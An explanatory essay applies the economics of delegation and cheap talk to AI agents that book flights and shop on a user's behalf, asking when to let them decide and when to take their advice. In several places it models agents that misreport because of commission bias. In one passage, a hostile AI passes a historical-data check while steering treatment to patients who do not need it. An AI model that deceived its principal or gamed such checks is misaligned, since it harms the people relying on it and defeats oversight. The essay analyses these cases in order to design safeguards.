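# Letting AI decide some matters and only advise on others

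## Acting or advising on a single decision

In partial delegation, one party hands some decisions to another and keeps the rest, taking the other's advice on the ones it keeps. Owners of firms have long worked this way with their managers. People now work this way with AI agents, which are programs built on language models that can search, fill in forms and spend money on a user's behalf. A traveller who asks an agent to arrange a flight will usually let it search, discard impractical connections and rank the remaining flights without checking in. These are delegated decisions. The agent then recommends a flight and waits for the traveller to decide whether to pay for it, which is a retained decision.

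The traveller could also give the AI more or less authority than this, either by handing over a card number and hearing about the ticket afterwards or by insisting on looking through every flight. Economists have a fairly well developed theory of this choice, most of it older than any AI agent. It starts from the simplest case of one decision and one adviser.

### The set-up

The principal is the party that starts with the authority, and the agent is the informed party that acts or advises. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) treats the human as the principal and the language model as the agent.

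Suppose the decision is how much to spend on the ticket. The right amount for this traveller is between $200 and $1,200, given the airlines' delay records, the connection times and the refund rules. That amount is the state, θ. The agent has searched and knows θ. The traveller knows only the range and, before hearing anything, considers every value in it equally likely. To simplify the algebra, let 0 stand for $200 and 1 for $1,200, so that a difference of 0.1 is $100.

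The agent leans towards more expensive tickets, perhaps because a booking site pays its developer a commission, or because training rewarded smooth trips but never saving money. Whatever θ is, the agent would pick θ + b, where b is its bias. (For software, "prefers" and "wants" are shorthand for what it would pick if left alone.) If y is the amount spent, the principal's loss is (y − θ)² and the agent's is (y − θ − b)². These losses are quadratic, so a ticket that misses the right price by $200 is four times as bad as one that misses by $100. Both sides are assumed to know b. This is a strong assumption for AI systems, and the report questions it later.

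### What advice can carry

With pure advice, the agent names a figure and the traveller then spends whatever seems best. Economists call this cheap talk, meaning that the figure costs nothing to name, binds nobody, and cannot be verified by the traveller.

Complete honesty cannot last under these conditions. In a fall 2025 lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare, the professor asks what would happen if the listener believed every report. In the flight example, an agent that found the right price was $500 would report $600, and the traveller would spend exactly what the agent wanted. But the traveller can work this out and so stops taking the figures at face value.

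Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that in any equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behaviour in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, the adviser in effect reports only which of several intervals the state lies in. Their proof contained some incorrect statements, which Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, but the theorem was correct.

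With two intervals, the agent says "low" when θ is below a cutoff t and "high" when it is above. The traveller spends the midpoint of the reported interval, which is t/2 for "low" and (1 + t)/2 for "high". At the cutoff, the agent must be indifferent between the two words, since otherwise it would switch words for values of θ just to one side. Its favourite amount there, t + b, must therefore be halfway between the two spending amounts, which gives t = 1/2 − 2b.

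With b = 0.1 the cutoff is 0.3, or $500. "Low" leads to a $350 ticket and "high" to an $850 one. An agent that has found $500 to be right would like to spend $600, which is $250 away from either. If it has found $480 to be right, it would like to spend $580, but $350 is $230 too low and $850 is $270 too high. It therefore honestly reports "low", because the messages are too coarse for it to raise the price by just $100.

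More intervals are possible when the bias is smaller. The indifference condition holds at every cutoff, which makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it, so the advice gets vaguer towards the end of the scale that the agent leans to. Even if the first interval has almost no length, N intervals take up at least 2N(N − 1)b, so they fit on a scale of length 1 only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. When b = 0.1, at most two intervals fit, because two need at least 0.4 of the scale and three would need at least 1.2. When b is 1/4 or more, even two intervals don't fit, and nothing the agent says is credible.

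The principal's average loss with N intervals is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is the loss from N equal intervals, and the second is the extra loss from their being unequal. At b = 0.1, with two intervals, the loss is 0.0308. At b = 0.3 there is only one interval, the whole scale, and the loss is 1/12, or 0.0833. The traveller would do just as well by ignoring the agent and spending $700.

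The agent gains nothing from this vagueness, because the traveller knows the agent's bias and corrects for it, so the average ticket costs what the traveller would want. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, use the fact that the adviser's loss under cheap talk equals the principal's loss plus b², the square of the bias.

These figures are also the best that plain one-shot advice can achieve. Advice always has another equilibrium, which game theorists call babbling, in which the adviser's words carry no information and the listener ignores them. Neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) considers this a practical disadvantage of advice, because delegation has only one equilibrium, so the two parties can't settle into a useless one.

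### Handing the decision over

Under full delegation, the agent buys the ticket. It always spends θ + b, so the traveller overpays by b and the principal's loss is b². However, the choice uses everything the agent knows.

At b = 0.1, the loss is 0.01 when the agent decides, about a third of the loss when it only advises. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows more generally that a principal does better by handing control to a better informed agent than by keeping control and asking for its advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's own uncertainty.

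When the bias is small, delegating loses less than taking advice, even though only a principal who keeps the decision can correct for the bias. Correcting for it loses a surprising amount of information. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, describe the distortion in communication as an order of magnitude larger than the distortion in the delegated decision. For a small bias b, the loss is roughly b/3 from advice and b² from delegation. With a bias of 0.01, or $10 on the ticket, advice can distinguish seven intervals and still loses 0.0033, about thirty times the 0.0001 lost by delegating.

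At b = 0.3 the order reverses, with a loss of 0.09 from delegation and 0.0833 from advice. But advice carries no information once b reaches 0.25, so the principal is making an uninformed guess. That guess beats full delegation when b is above 1/√12, about 0.289. Informative advice never beats full delegation in this example, because whenever two or more intervals fit, the second term of the loss formula is by itself at least b², the loss from delegation.

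*Informational control and organizational design* shows that Dessein's ranking can reverse if the principal can limit how precise the expert's information is. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof list other cases in which delegation can be the worse choice: the principal has private information too, the adviser is only partly informed, or the size and direction of the bias depend on what the adviser has found out. The last case might easily apply to an AI agent. For example, b is not constant for an assistant whose recommendations match the traveller's interests on most routes and diverge only where one airline pays a commission.

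### Delegation with a cap

Full delegation also wastes money. When the right price is near $1,200, an agent with a bias of $100 will spend close to $1,300, which is more than the ticket is worth in any state. The principal can rule out such choices by limiting the agent to a delegation set, the range within which it may choose freely. The simplest delegation set is every price up to a cap.

The cap should equal the principal's best guess about the state, given that the state is high enough for the cap to bind (Ball and Gao, 2023, *Benefiting from Bias*). If the agent first hits the cap at θ̂, this means θ̂ + b = E[θ | θ ≥ θ̂]. On the uniform scale the right-hand side is (1 + θ̂)/2, so θ̂ = 1 − 2b and the cap is 1 − b. For the traveller facing a $100 bias, the cap is $1,100. The agent hits it once the right price reaches $1,000, and $1,100 is what the traveller would choose knowing only that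 the right price lies between $1,000 and $1,200.

The loss is b² over the stretch of length 1 − 2b where the agent is free, and it averages only b²/3 over the remaining 2b, where the agent always spends the cap. Weighting each loss by the length of its stretch gives a total of b² − 4b³/3, which is 0.0087 at b = 0.1 and 0.054 at b = 0.3. The dollar figures in the table are the square roots of the losses, a rough measure of how far a typical ticket is from the right price.

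| Arrangement | Bias 0.1 ($100) | Bias 0.3 ($300) |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 0.0308 ($176) | 0.0833 ($289) |
| Full delegation | 0.0100 ($100) | 0.0900 ($300) |
| Delegation with a cap at 1 − b | 0.0087 ($93) | 0.0540 ($232) |

With the small bias, most of the gain comes from delegating at all, and the cap adds little. With the large bias, the agent is not worth consulting or allowing to decide without a limit, but a $900 cap makes it worth using. Delegating with a cap beats both alternatives until b reaches 1/2, where the cap has fallen to $700 and the agent has no real choice left.

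The idea goes back to Holmström in 1977, although accounts differ on how much he proved. Ball and Gao credit him with showing that an interval is optimal in the uniform case. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, say that he considered only intervals from the start, and that Melumad and Shibano solved for the optimal rule in 1991. The result also holds more generally. Goltsman and colleagues allowed rules that respond to the agent's report with a lottery over decisions, and found that a simple cap was still optimal. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, found that a single interval is also optimal for other distributions and preferences, provided the two parties' preferences are close enough.

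The cap can fail to be optimal when low states are much more common than high ones. In their 2004 paper, Alonso and Matouschek consider a truncated exponential distribution, in which higher states are less likely and a scale parameter sets how quickly the probability falls. The cap is optimal if the agent's bias is smaller than that parameter, but if the bias is larger, the principal should decide without the agent's input.

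Changing how the agent's message reaches the principal can make advice more useful. Goltsman and colleagues study a neutral mediator who hears the agent's report and passes on a deliberately blurred recommendation. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) finds the same benefit in a channel that sometimes garbles the message, because errors of the right kind make the agent willing to reveal more. Both devices can improve on direct talk, but neither does as well for the principal as committing to a rule in advance. So in the standard model, a principal who can enforce a cap has no reason to rely on advice alone, however well it is arranged.

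### What the cap depends on

This result assumes that the traveller can enforce the cap. If the traveller keeps the card and only promises to approve any request up to $1,100, a request for $600 reveals that the right price is $500, and the traveller is tempted to break the promise and buy the $500 ticket. An agent that expects this will stop making revealing requests. Alonso and Matouschek (2004) model a principal who deals with a long series of agents and so has a reputation to lose. The cap works if the principal can resist a temptation of size b. A principal with less commitment can do no better than offer a short menu of fixed options, a little like the intervals of cheap talk.

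Firms struggle to promise that an employee's decision will stand, because an owner can always overrule it. Such a promise is arguably easier to keep with software. If an agent buys non-refundable tickets directly with a payment card that has a hard $1,100 limit, it can't exceed the limit, and the principal can't reverse the purchase for a refund. A principal could instead keep the right to refuse each purchase, but Dessein found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off.

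The other weak assumption is that everyone knows the bias, b. Users of AI systems often don't, and may hold confident but wrong beliefs about it. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) models a user who decides whether to delegate based on such beliefs. Uncertainty about the bias alone does not rule out a cap. In *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, Tanner (2018) showed that if the principal dislikes large errors strongly enough, the best policy is to set the same cap for every possible agent. When the dislike is weaker, the principal does better by offering different terms and letting each agent choose among them.

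*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) considers a harder case, in which a designer asks an AI which patients to treat without knowing whether it is aligned or hostile. The designer can check its answers against historical data, but this is weak protection. Suppose 40% of patients need a treatment and some attribute identifies exactly those patients. A hostile AI can report that two in three of the other 60% need it and none of the 40% do. The overall figure is still 40%, so the check passes, and the designer treats the 60% who do not need it. However, the designer can control how many people the AI's answer affects. If only 25% of the population needs treatment, and the AI sees only an attribute that separates 1% of the population from the rest, it can cause the wrong treatment of at most 1%. Like the traveller's cap on price, this limit bounds the damage without requiring the principal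 to know the agent's aims.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) similarly concludes that delegating to a misaligned system can be rational in a particular context, but that delegating everything to a system requires near-perfect alignment.

The standard model also assumes that the agent already knows the state. Ball and Gao ask what happens if the agent must first make an effort to learn it. When the bias is small, the best delegation set still has a cap, but it also excludes choices in the middle, around the one the agent would make if it had learned nothing. An agent that skips the work then can't fall back on that default. In the flight example, this would mean forbidding mid-priced tickets, so that the agent has to find out whether a cheap or an expensive one is right. The rule may be worthwhile even though it sometimes blocks a ticket that both sides would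 have liked. For some levels of required effort, Ball and Gao even find that the principal prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one, because the principal loses less by ruling out the biased agent's default.

The evidence on how people make this choice is mixed. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof ran a laboratory experiment with 466 participants, in which a "manager" chose among three projects and only a "worker" knew which was best. In three of the four possible states the two wanted the same project, and in the fourth they wanted opposite ones. When managers had to delegate, they allowed workers fewer projects as conflict became more likely, much as the theory predicts. The average number allowed fell from 2.6 to 1.9 to 1.7 as the chance of the conflict state rose from 25% to 40% to 60%. But when managers could choose whether to delegate, they often kept the decision and asked for advice.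 The advice was better than the simplest equilibria predict, because workers mostly told the truth except when interests clashed.

These managers were not necessarily mistaken. Their workers had no constant bias, and in that setting, at intermediate levels of conflict, there is an equilibrium in which the manager responds unpredictably to some messages and does better than under any delegation set. So the case for the cap over advice is strong when the agent leans the same way in every state, and weaker when its interests usually match the principal's but occasionally clash.

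Each of these models covers a single decision, but a trip involves several. The agent that knows which flight is right probably also knows something about the hotel and the dates, and its bias may differ on each. Its advice about the hotel can reveal what it knows about the flight, and a ticket it has already bought changes which hotel makes sense. A cap set for the ticket alone does not account for these links. Alonso (2009), in *Strategic control and strategic communication*, found that when two activities reinforce each other, giving the agent control of one can improve its advice on the other by enough to make up for the lost control. Comparing acting with advising on a single decision cannot reveal this effect or show which decisions a principal should hand over when the same agent faces several at once.

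## Dividing authority when decisions are unconnected

Suppose the traveller's agent also shops for a laptop. The right price is again somewhere between $200 and $1,200, with every value equally likely, but the agent's bias is $300 instead of the $100 on the ticket, because electronics shops pay its developer more. There are four ways to divide two purchases between the traveller and the agent, and 1,024 ways to divide ten. Under certain conditions, though, the traveller can decide separately who should make each purchase.

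### The separable case

For the traveller to consider each purchase separately, the losses have to be additive, so that a bad ticket adds the same loss whether or not the laptop was also a bad buy. The states have to be independent, meaning that knowing the right price for the ticket doesn't help predict the right price for the laptop. The traveller also has to use what the agent says about each purchase only for that purchase. The expected loss on each purchase then depends only on who makes it, so minimizing each loss minimizes the total. For each purchase, the traveller therefore compares D, the loss from delegating, with A, the loss from deciding on the agent's advice.

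For the ticket, D is 0.0100 and A is 0.0308, so the agent should buy it. For the laptop, D is 0.0900 and A is 0.0833, so the traveller should. This division loses 0.0933 in total. Delegating both would lose 0.1000, retaining both 0.1142, and the reverse division 0.1208. (If the traveller can enforce a cap on each purchase, the agent should buy both, for a total of 0.0627.)

Dividing the purchases is worthwhile only because the bias differs between them. If both purchases had the same bias and uncertainty, one party should make both. Alonso finds a similar result even for two activities that affect each other. When the activities are symmetric, sharing control is never better than giving one party control of both, as long as the quality of the agent's communication does not depend on who controls what.

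The conditions are easy to break. Habermacher (2022), in *Authority and Specialization under Informational Interdependence*, models a multinational whose headquarters must choose designs for two products. The total loss is the sum of the losses from each design, and the two relevant technological attributes are independent, but each attribute can affect both designs. If each design depends only on its own attribute, headquarters can let a subsidiary choose a design whenever the information gathered there makes up for the subsidiary's different preferences. Otherwise, control over one design also changes what managers learn and report about the other. Levy and Razin (2007), in *On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, show that an adviser can communicate less because advice on one matter often reveals something about others. Even unrelated purchases, such as a flight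 and a laptop, become connected if they come out of the same tight budget.

### Higher stakes

A common rule gives routine matters to AI and high-stakes matters to humans. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, suggests a less strict version, in which critical tasks may need accurate, resource-intensive oversight while routine ones can do with less. It lists criticality as one of eleven task characteristics, along with others such as reversibility and how easily someone can verify the result.

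The separable case is a good test of the rule because the decisions don't affect each other. Let k be a weight for the stakes, so that the principal's loss is k(y − θ)² and the agent's is k(y − θ − b)². The agent still wants θ + b. When it only advises, the cutoffs at which it is indifferent between two messages stay the same, because k multiplies both sides of the equation that defines them. The advice is therefore as vague as before, and the principal's losses from delegation and advice change from D and A to kD and kA. If D was smaller than A, kD is smaller than kA.

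Stakes alone therefore never change who should decide, only how much is lost by assigning the decision to the wrong party. At k = 100, keeping the ticket decision loses 3.08, while delegating it loses 1.00. A traveller who takes the decision back because it has become important makes a mistake a hundred times larger than before.

People seem at least slightly more inclined to choose a human adviser over a more reliable program when more is at stake. In *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026) asked 150 students to choose an adviser for an imaginary company. A management consultant gave successful advice in 60% of cases and a computer program in 70%. The consultant was chosen by 17% of students when the decision hardly mattered to the company, and by 31% when failure could threaten its existence. Caution can't justify choosing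 the consultant more often, because both advisers lead to the same two outcomes and the program makes the good one more likely. The evidence is fairly weak (p = 0.056), although the effect was clearer among the 99 business students, where the share rose from 12% to 36%. Students in both groups also earned the same €1 for a success, so the stakes differed only for the imaginary company.

"High stakes" sometimes means that the right answer could lie anywhere in a much wider range. Suppose the agent is buying a car whose right price is between $20,000 and $30,000, and its bias is still $300, which is only 0.03 of the range. Delegating the decision misses the right price by $300, while relying on advice, which can now distinguish four intervals, typically misses it by about $985. So the traveller should keep the laptop decision and delegate the much bigger car decision. This follows from Dessein's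 result that what matters is the size of the conflict of interest relative to the principal's uncertainty.

If the agent's bias grows in proportion to the range, as it might with a percentage commission, the ranking does not change. Deimen and Szalay (2024), in *Communication in the Shadow of Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern in a model where the two sides disagree more when the decision calls for a larger adjustment. In their model, stretching the state linearly makes both communication and delegation worse but does not change which is better.

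### The cost of a human decision

The calculation so far treats the human's time as free. Suppose that every decision the traveller makes costs a fixed amount c in time and attention. Retaining a decision now costs kA + c, so it pays only if

k(D − A) > c.

For the ticket, D − A is negative, so the traveller should not keep the decision, however high the stakes. For the laptop, D − A is 1/150, so the traveller should keep the decision only if k is more than 150 times c. If c is $5 and k is the cost to the traveller of missing the right price by the full $1,000, the traveller should keep the laptop decision when k is above $750.

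| Stakes (k) | Ticket: delegate | Ticket: retain | Laptop: delegate | Laptop: retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $5 | $20 | $45 | $47 |
| $1,000 | $10 | $36 | $90 | $88 |
| $10,000 | $100 | $313 | $900 | $838 |

So the common rule is partly right, but it holds only for matters on which the agent is biased enough that the human would want to decide if deciding were free. The threshold also depends heavily on the bias. At a bias of $500, D − A is 1/6, and the traveller should keep any decision with k above $30. A principal who sorts decisions by stakes alone will hand over small matters even when the agent is badly biased on them, and keep large ones even when it is nearly reliable.

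Even this part of the rule no longer holds if the traveller can enforce a cap. With a $900 cap, delegating the laptop decision is better than deciding on advice, so the traveller should delegate it whatever the stakes.

Delegation also has fixed costs, which have the opposite effect. Tomašev and colleagues count negotiation, contracts and verification among them, and note that for a small enough task this overhead can exceed the task's value. Suppose setting up a payment card with a limit takes $20 worth of the traveller's time, while choosing the ticket takes $5 worth. Delegating the ticket is then worthwhile only if k is above $720. In this case the human should keep the small decisions and delegate the large ones, the reverse of the common rule. Tomašev and colleagues also expect rigorous monitoring to make AI delegation more expensive for high-consequence tasks, possibly to the point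 where a human delegate is cheaper. Because this cost rises with the stakes, it could restore the common rule.

### What else could justify the rule

The human may know things that the agent doesn't, perhaps especially about the matters that affect them most. The forum post *Local Trust* gives the example of Alice, a forecaster who is clearly better than we are. When Alice puts the chance of an event at 75%, our best estimate after adding what we know might still be 70%.

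The agent's bias may also grow with the stakes, but this changes the ranking only if the bias grows faster than the range of possible answers, as the car example shows.

Often the principal does not know the bias and worries more about the worst case when more is at stake. In Fudenberg and Liang's treatment model, a designer who gives the worst case more weight relies on the AI less. But the designer stops using it first for patient groups where historical data nearly settle whether to treat, and last for groups where patients are about as likely to need treatment as not.

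Irreversibility is probably the best reason to let an AI advise on a decision but not make it. If the principal can undo a mistake, the loss is at most what it takes to undo it. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter limits on trades, database deletions and external emails than on drafts.

Finally, someone may have to be accountable for the result. Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI delegation can spread responsibility so thinly that nobody clearly bears it. This could be a reason to have a named person decide even where the agent would decide better.

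High stakes often come with one or more of these, which is presumably why the rule feels right, but either can occur without the other. It may be safer to let an AI buy an expensive laptop with a thirty-day return period than a cheap nonrefundable ticket.

### Trusting an agent with everything

A principal who treats each decision separately also never has to decide whether the agent is trustworthy in general, which is a very demanding standard.

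Suppose an agent shares the principal's values and differs only in its beliefs. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) ask when a principal would give such an expert power of attorney over any decision at all. The condition, which they call total trust, is that when the principal learns that the expert's estimate of a quantity is at least t, the principal's own estimate must also be at least t, for every quantity and every t.

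*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* extends this to agents whose values may also differ from the principal's. According to its theorem, it is rational to delegate every possible decision if and only if the agent shares every strict preference between acts that the principal would have after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants. This condition also implies that whenever the agent thinks one event more likely than another, the principal would, after learning this much about the agent, think it at least as likely.

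The proof uses any single disagreement between the agent and the traveller to construct a decision that the traveller should not delegate. For example, the agent with the $100 bias could be offered two deals that are identical unless the right price turns out to be between $500 and $510. In that case, one deal provides a $500 ticket and the other a $600 ticket. The agent would choose the second deal, but the traveller would choose the first. The proof requires that for any two acts there is a third that matches one of them if some event happens and the other if it doesn't. Tickets aren't sold that way in practice, so a real class of decisions can be much safer to delegate than "everything".

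The paper illustrates this with a bet on rain. The principal thinks rain is 50% likely and will be offered a bet at a price x, not yet known, that pays 1 if it rains. The agent will put the chance at either 60% or 40%. The principal considers the agent very underconfident and is sure it will rain if the agent says 60% and stay dry if the agent says 40%. At any price between 0.4 and 0.6, the agent takes the bet exactly when it is going to rain. At 0.9 the agent always refuses, but so would the principal acting alone, and at 0.2 both would always accept. Delegating is therefore at least as good as deciding alone at every price, even though a principal who heard "60%" would want to accept the bet at 0.9 and the agent would refuse it.

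Deciding alone is a rather weak alternative, however, because a principal who could see the agent's forecast before deciding would do better still. At a price of 0.9, that principal would win 0.1 on every rainy day, while the agent would win nothing. But the agent might not report its forecast honestly, because a difference in beliefs can distort advice in much the same way as a bias. The agent thinks the bet is a bad one at that price, so if it knows how the principal will react to "60%", it has a reason to say "40%".

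In the rain example the two parties want the same thing, but in another of the paper's examples they are misaligned. Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. She expects 2 from opening it, so she always does. Bob can first rule out one of the two values that are not in the box, but he is equally likely to value the contents at 4 more or 3 less than Alice does. If Bob shared her values, letting him decide would earn her 2.33 on average. With his actual values it earns her 1.92, slightly less than the 2 she expects from deciding herself, so she should keep the decision.

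Much worse misalignment can be tolerable if the agent has access to better options, which the paper calls its reach. Suppose Alice is equally likely to face any of three boxes and, deciding sensibly, averages 0.67. Bob reasons exactly as she does but may also face two better boxes, and averages 1.9. Even if he kept a fee of 1 each time, she would gain from delegating. Even an agent that tries to minimise Alice's payoff is worth using if the worst of its options is better than the best of hers. Greater reach can also make things worse if it includes options much worse than any of hers.

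All of this assumes that both parties are Bayesian, meaning that they hold coherent probabilities and maximise expected utility. The theorem also assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values. The paper concedes that neural networks may have inconsistent preferences or behave differently in different contexts, and argues that this strengthens the case against universal delegation, because a standard that is hard to meet with rational, well-understood agents will be harder to meet with opaque ones. That seems right, but it also weakens the case for delegating some decisions. Delegating one class of decisions is rational only if the principal can say roughly which problems will come up and how the agent will behave on them, and both are harder to predict when the agent's behaviour shifts with context.

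Experience can replace some of this foresight. The paper simulates a principal who repeatedly chooses whether to delegate and learns from the payoffs. The principal settles on the right policy as long as the payoffs don't vary too much. This works for low-stakes decisions that come up often, such as booking short-haul flights, where the principal can accept a few bad tickets while finding out how biased the agent is. It works much less well for a decision that the principal will face only once and must get right. This is a sound reason to delegate low-stakes matters first, even though the stakes don't affect who would decide better.

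## Advice on several retained decisions at once

The traveller now keeps the decisions on two purchases, a laptop and a phone, and asks the agent about both. The right price of each is again between $200 and $1,200, with every value equally likely, and the agent would like to spend $300 too much on each. With a bias that large, its advice on either one alone is worthless, so a traveller who treats the purchases separately will spend $700 on each. But the agent can still give believable advice by comparing the two.

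### Why a ranking is credible

Suppose the agent says only which purchase deserves the larger budget. If the traveller believes it, the best estimate is 2/3 of the way up the range for that purchase and 1/3 for the other, because these are the averages of the larger and smaller of two independent draws. The traveller therefore spends $867 on the first and $533 on the second.

The agent would like to raise both figures, but it cannot do so by ranking them. The traveller spends $1,400 in total whichever ranking the agent gives, so the agent affects only which purchase gets the larger share. If the right prices are θ₁ for the laptop and θ₂ for the phone, and θ₁ is higher, lying about the order raises the agent's loss by 2(θ₁ − θ₂)/3. This increase does not depend on the bias b, so the agent is honest however large b is.

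*Comparative cheap talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2007) shows that this works whenever the issues look alike in advance and both sides gain more from a higher action when the state is higher. The two sides then disagree about how high the actions should be but agree on their order.

The ranking cuts the traveller's loss on each purchase, which equals the variance of its right price, from 1/12 to 1/18. Longer rankings reduce the loss further. With N purchases, the traveller puts the jth lowest at j/(N + 1) of the way up the range, and the average loss on each is 1/(6(N + 1)).

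| Purchases ranked | Loss on each | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (nothing to compare) | 0.0833 | $289 |
| 2 | 0.0556 | $236 |
| 5 | 0.0278 | $167 |
| 10 | 0.0152 | $123 |
| 20 | 0.0079 | $89 |

Full delegation gains nothing from extra purchases, as Chakraborty and Harbaugh point out. With a $300 bias it loses 0.09 on each, and a separate $900 cap on each brings this down to 0.054. Ranking two purchases does almost as well as the caps, and ranking three does better. So a traveller who should delegate a single laptop under a cap should keep the decisions when there are three or more similar ones to rank. With a $100 bias, though, it takes 19 purchases before a ranking beats separate caps. (A principal who can commit in advance to a menu covering several purchases together always does at least as well as with advice.)

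A ranking also leaves out whatever the items have in common. A stock analyst who ranks many stocks reveals how each differs from the market, but not whether the market will rise or fall. Similarly, if the agent has learned that this is a bad month to buy any electronics, a ranking of laptops and phones won't show that.

### An adviser who wants everything funded

The adviser doesn't have to care about getting the amount right. Suppose a department head wants every project funded, but prefers funding for the better ones, and a finance office funds a project only if its expected value is at least 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without advice, the office expects 0.5 from each project and funds none. If the department head ranks two of them, the office expects 2/3 from the better one and funds it. The department head has no reason to lie, because only one project will be funded and the head would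 rather it be the better one. Chakraborty and Harbaugh tell this story about a professor recommending students to an employer.

With three projects, a complete ranking leads to estimates of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, so the office again funds one. But the department head could name the top two without saying which is better. The office then expects 5/8 from each and funds both. With very many projects, a complete ranking gets 40% of them funded and a well-chosen vague grouping gets 80%. Both ways of reporting are equilibria, and the office prefers the complete ranking while the department head prefers the vague grouping. A principal who asks an AI agent for advice on a long list should therefore probably insist on a complete ranking rather than accept a large group of items that the agent calls equally good.

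### Unequal stakes

The stakes cancelled out in the last section, where the traveller compared advice with delegation on a single purchase, but the agent's stakes in one purchase relative to another affect how it ranks them. Suppose the agent has a $500 bias on each purchase but cares twice as much about the laptop. If the traveller took its ranking at face value, the agent would put the phone first only when the phone's right price was more than double the laptop's, with both measured from the bottom of the range.

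The traveller can allow for this, within limits, by treating "the laptop" as weak evidence and "the phone" as strong evidence. Chakraborty and Harbaugh find that with a bias of $500, a credible comparison is possible as long as neither purchase matters more than three times as much to the agent as the other. With a bias of $1,000, the limit falls to 5/3 times.

These limits come from the agent with the best possible reason to put the phone first, because the phone is worth $1,200 and the laptop $200. Say the traveller takes "the phone" to mean exactly this, and otherwise spends $700 on each. If the laptop matters r times as much to the agent, an honest report costs it (r + 1)b², while hiding the truth costs it r(b − 1/2)² + (b + 1/2)². Honesty is cheaper only if

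r < (4b + 1)/(4b − 1).

This gives a limit of 3 at b = 0.5 and 5/3 at b = 1. At the $300 bias the limit is 11, so moderately biased agents can still make useful comparisons when their stakes are very lopsided.

Unequal biases do less harm, and can even help. In one of Chakraborty and Harbaugh's examples, the bias is 1 on the first issue and 1/4 on the second, and 1/4 is just enough to make advice on the second issue alone worthless. For the traveller, these biases are $1,000 on the laptop and $250 on the phone. One of the agent's two messages leads to a $740 laptop and a $310 phone, and the other to a $690 laptop and an $810 phone. The agent is believable when it recommends the more expensive phone because doing so means accepting a laptop that is $50 cheaper, which is a real sacrifice given its strong bias toward an expensive laptop.

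The limits disappear if the adviser cares only about what the principal ends up believing or spending, not about the truth. Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, show that such an adviser can make a credible comparison whatever its stakes, provided the listener knows them. Their example is a news network that gains from making either of two scandals look serious, but four times as much from the first. The seriousness of the two scandals can be drawn as a point in a square, with a straight line through the centre dividing the square in two. The network reports which side of the line the point is on. Turning the line through half a circle swaps the two messages, so whichever message was better for the network at first is worse at the end. At some angle in between, the network gains equally from both and has no reason to lie.

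If each scandal's seriousness is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, playing up the first at that angle raises the audience's estimate of its seriousness from 0.5 to only 0.56 and lowers their estimate for the second to 0.26. Playing up the second raises the estimate for the second to 0.74 and lowers the estimate for the first to 0.44. Nearly all the information is about the second scandal, which the network cares less about.

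A shopping agent that earns the same commission on every sale fits this model quite well. In another of the paper's examples, telling a customer which of two products is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and also benefits the customer. But the customer needs to know how the commissions compare. If the customer knows only that the adviser has one of several possible patterns of bias, some advice can still be credible as long as the adviser knows about more matters than there are possible patterns. A traveller who can't tell which of two companies pays the agent's developer should therefore ask about at least three products.

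### When knowing more makes an adviser less honest

In all these examples, each fact is relevant to one decision. Habermacher, in *Essays on Strategic Communication*, studies facts that are relevant to several decisions and finds that an expert with broad knowledge can be less credible than a specialist.

For example, the right budgets for a ticket and a hotel might both depend on how important the trip is and how busy the city will be. Suppose importance counts for 60% of the ticket budget and 40% of the hotel budget, and busyness counts for the rest of each. The agent has one rough indication of each fact, either "high" or "low". "High" raises the best estimate of that fact from 1/2 to 2/3, and "low" lowers it to 1/3. The agent is biased only about the ticket.

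An agent that has looked only into the trip's importance can lie by reporting "high" instead of "low". This adds $200 to the ticket and $133 to the hotel, so the lie is worth telling only if the agent's bias is above $144. An agent that also knows whether the city is busy can tell a subtler lie. When the trip is unimportant and the city is busy, it can report that the trip is important and the city is quiet, which adds only $67 to the ticket and takes $67 off the hotel. Because this distortion is smaller, the lie is worth telling for any agent with a bias above $67.

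This is a reason to give an advisory agent only the information it needs for its own question. Habermacher similarly finds that a firm's headquarters benefits from restricting a manager's access to information that it doesn't expect the manager to reveal.

A second bias can also make an adviser more honest. Suppose the agent that knows only how important the trip is leans towards too expensive a ticket and, by the same amount, towards too cheap a hotel. It then tells the truth as long as each bias is no more than $433, because exaggerating the trip's importance would get it a better ticket but also a more expensive hotel, which it doesn't want.

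### Two advisers

A traveller can also ask two agents. If both lean towards spending too much on a ticket, the traveller can simply believe the lower figure. When one agent tells the truth, the other gains nothing by going higher, because the traveller ignores the higher figure, and it loses by going lower, so neither has a reason to lie if the other is honest. Battaglini (1999), a draft of a paper on multiple advisers, points out two weaknesses in equilibria of this kind. The advisers can agree beforehand to exaggerate together, which leaves neither worse off, and the equilibrium breaks down if there is even a tiny chance that an adviser has made a mistake.

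A more robust method works when there are two or more decisions. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, showed that two advisers can then almost always reveal everything, however large their biases. In the simplest case, one agent is biased only about the ticket and the other only about the hotel, so the traveller asks the first about the hotel and the second about the ticket, and ignores anything else they say.

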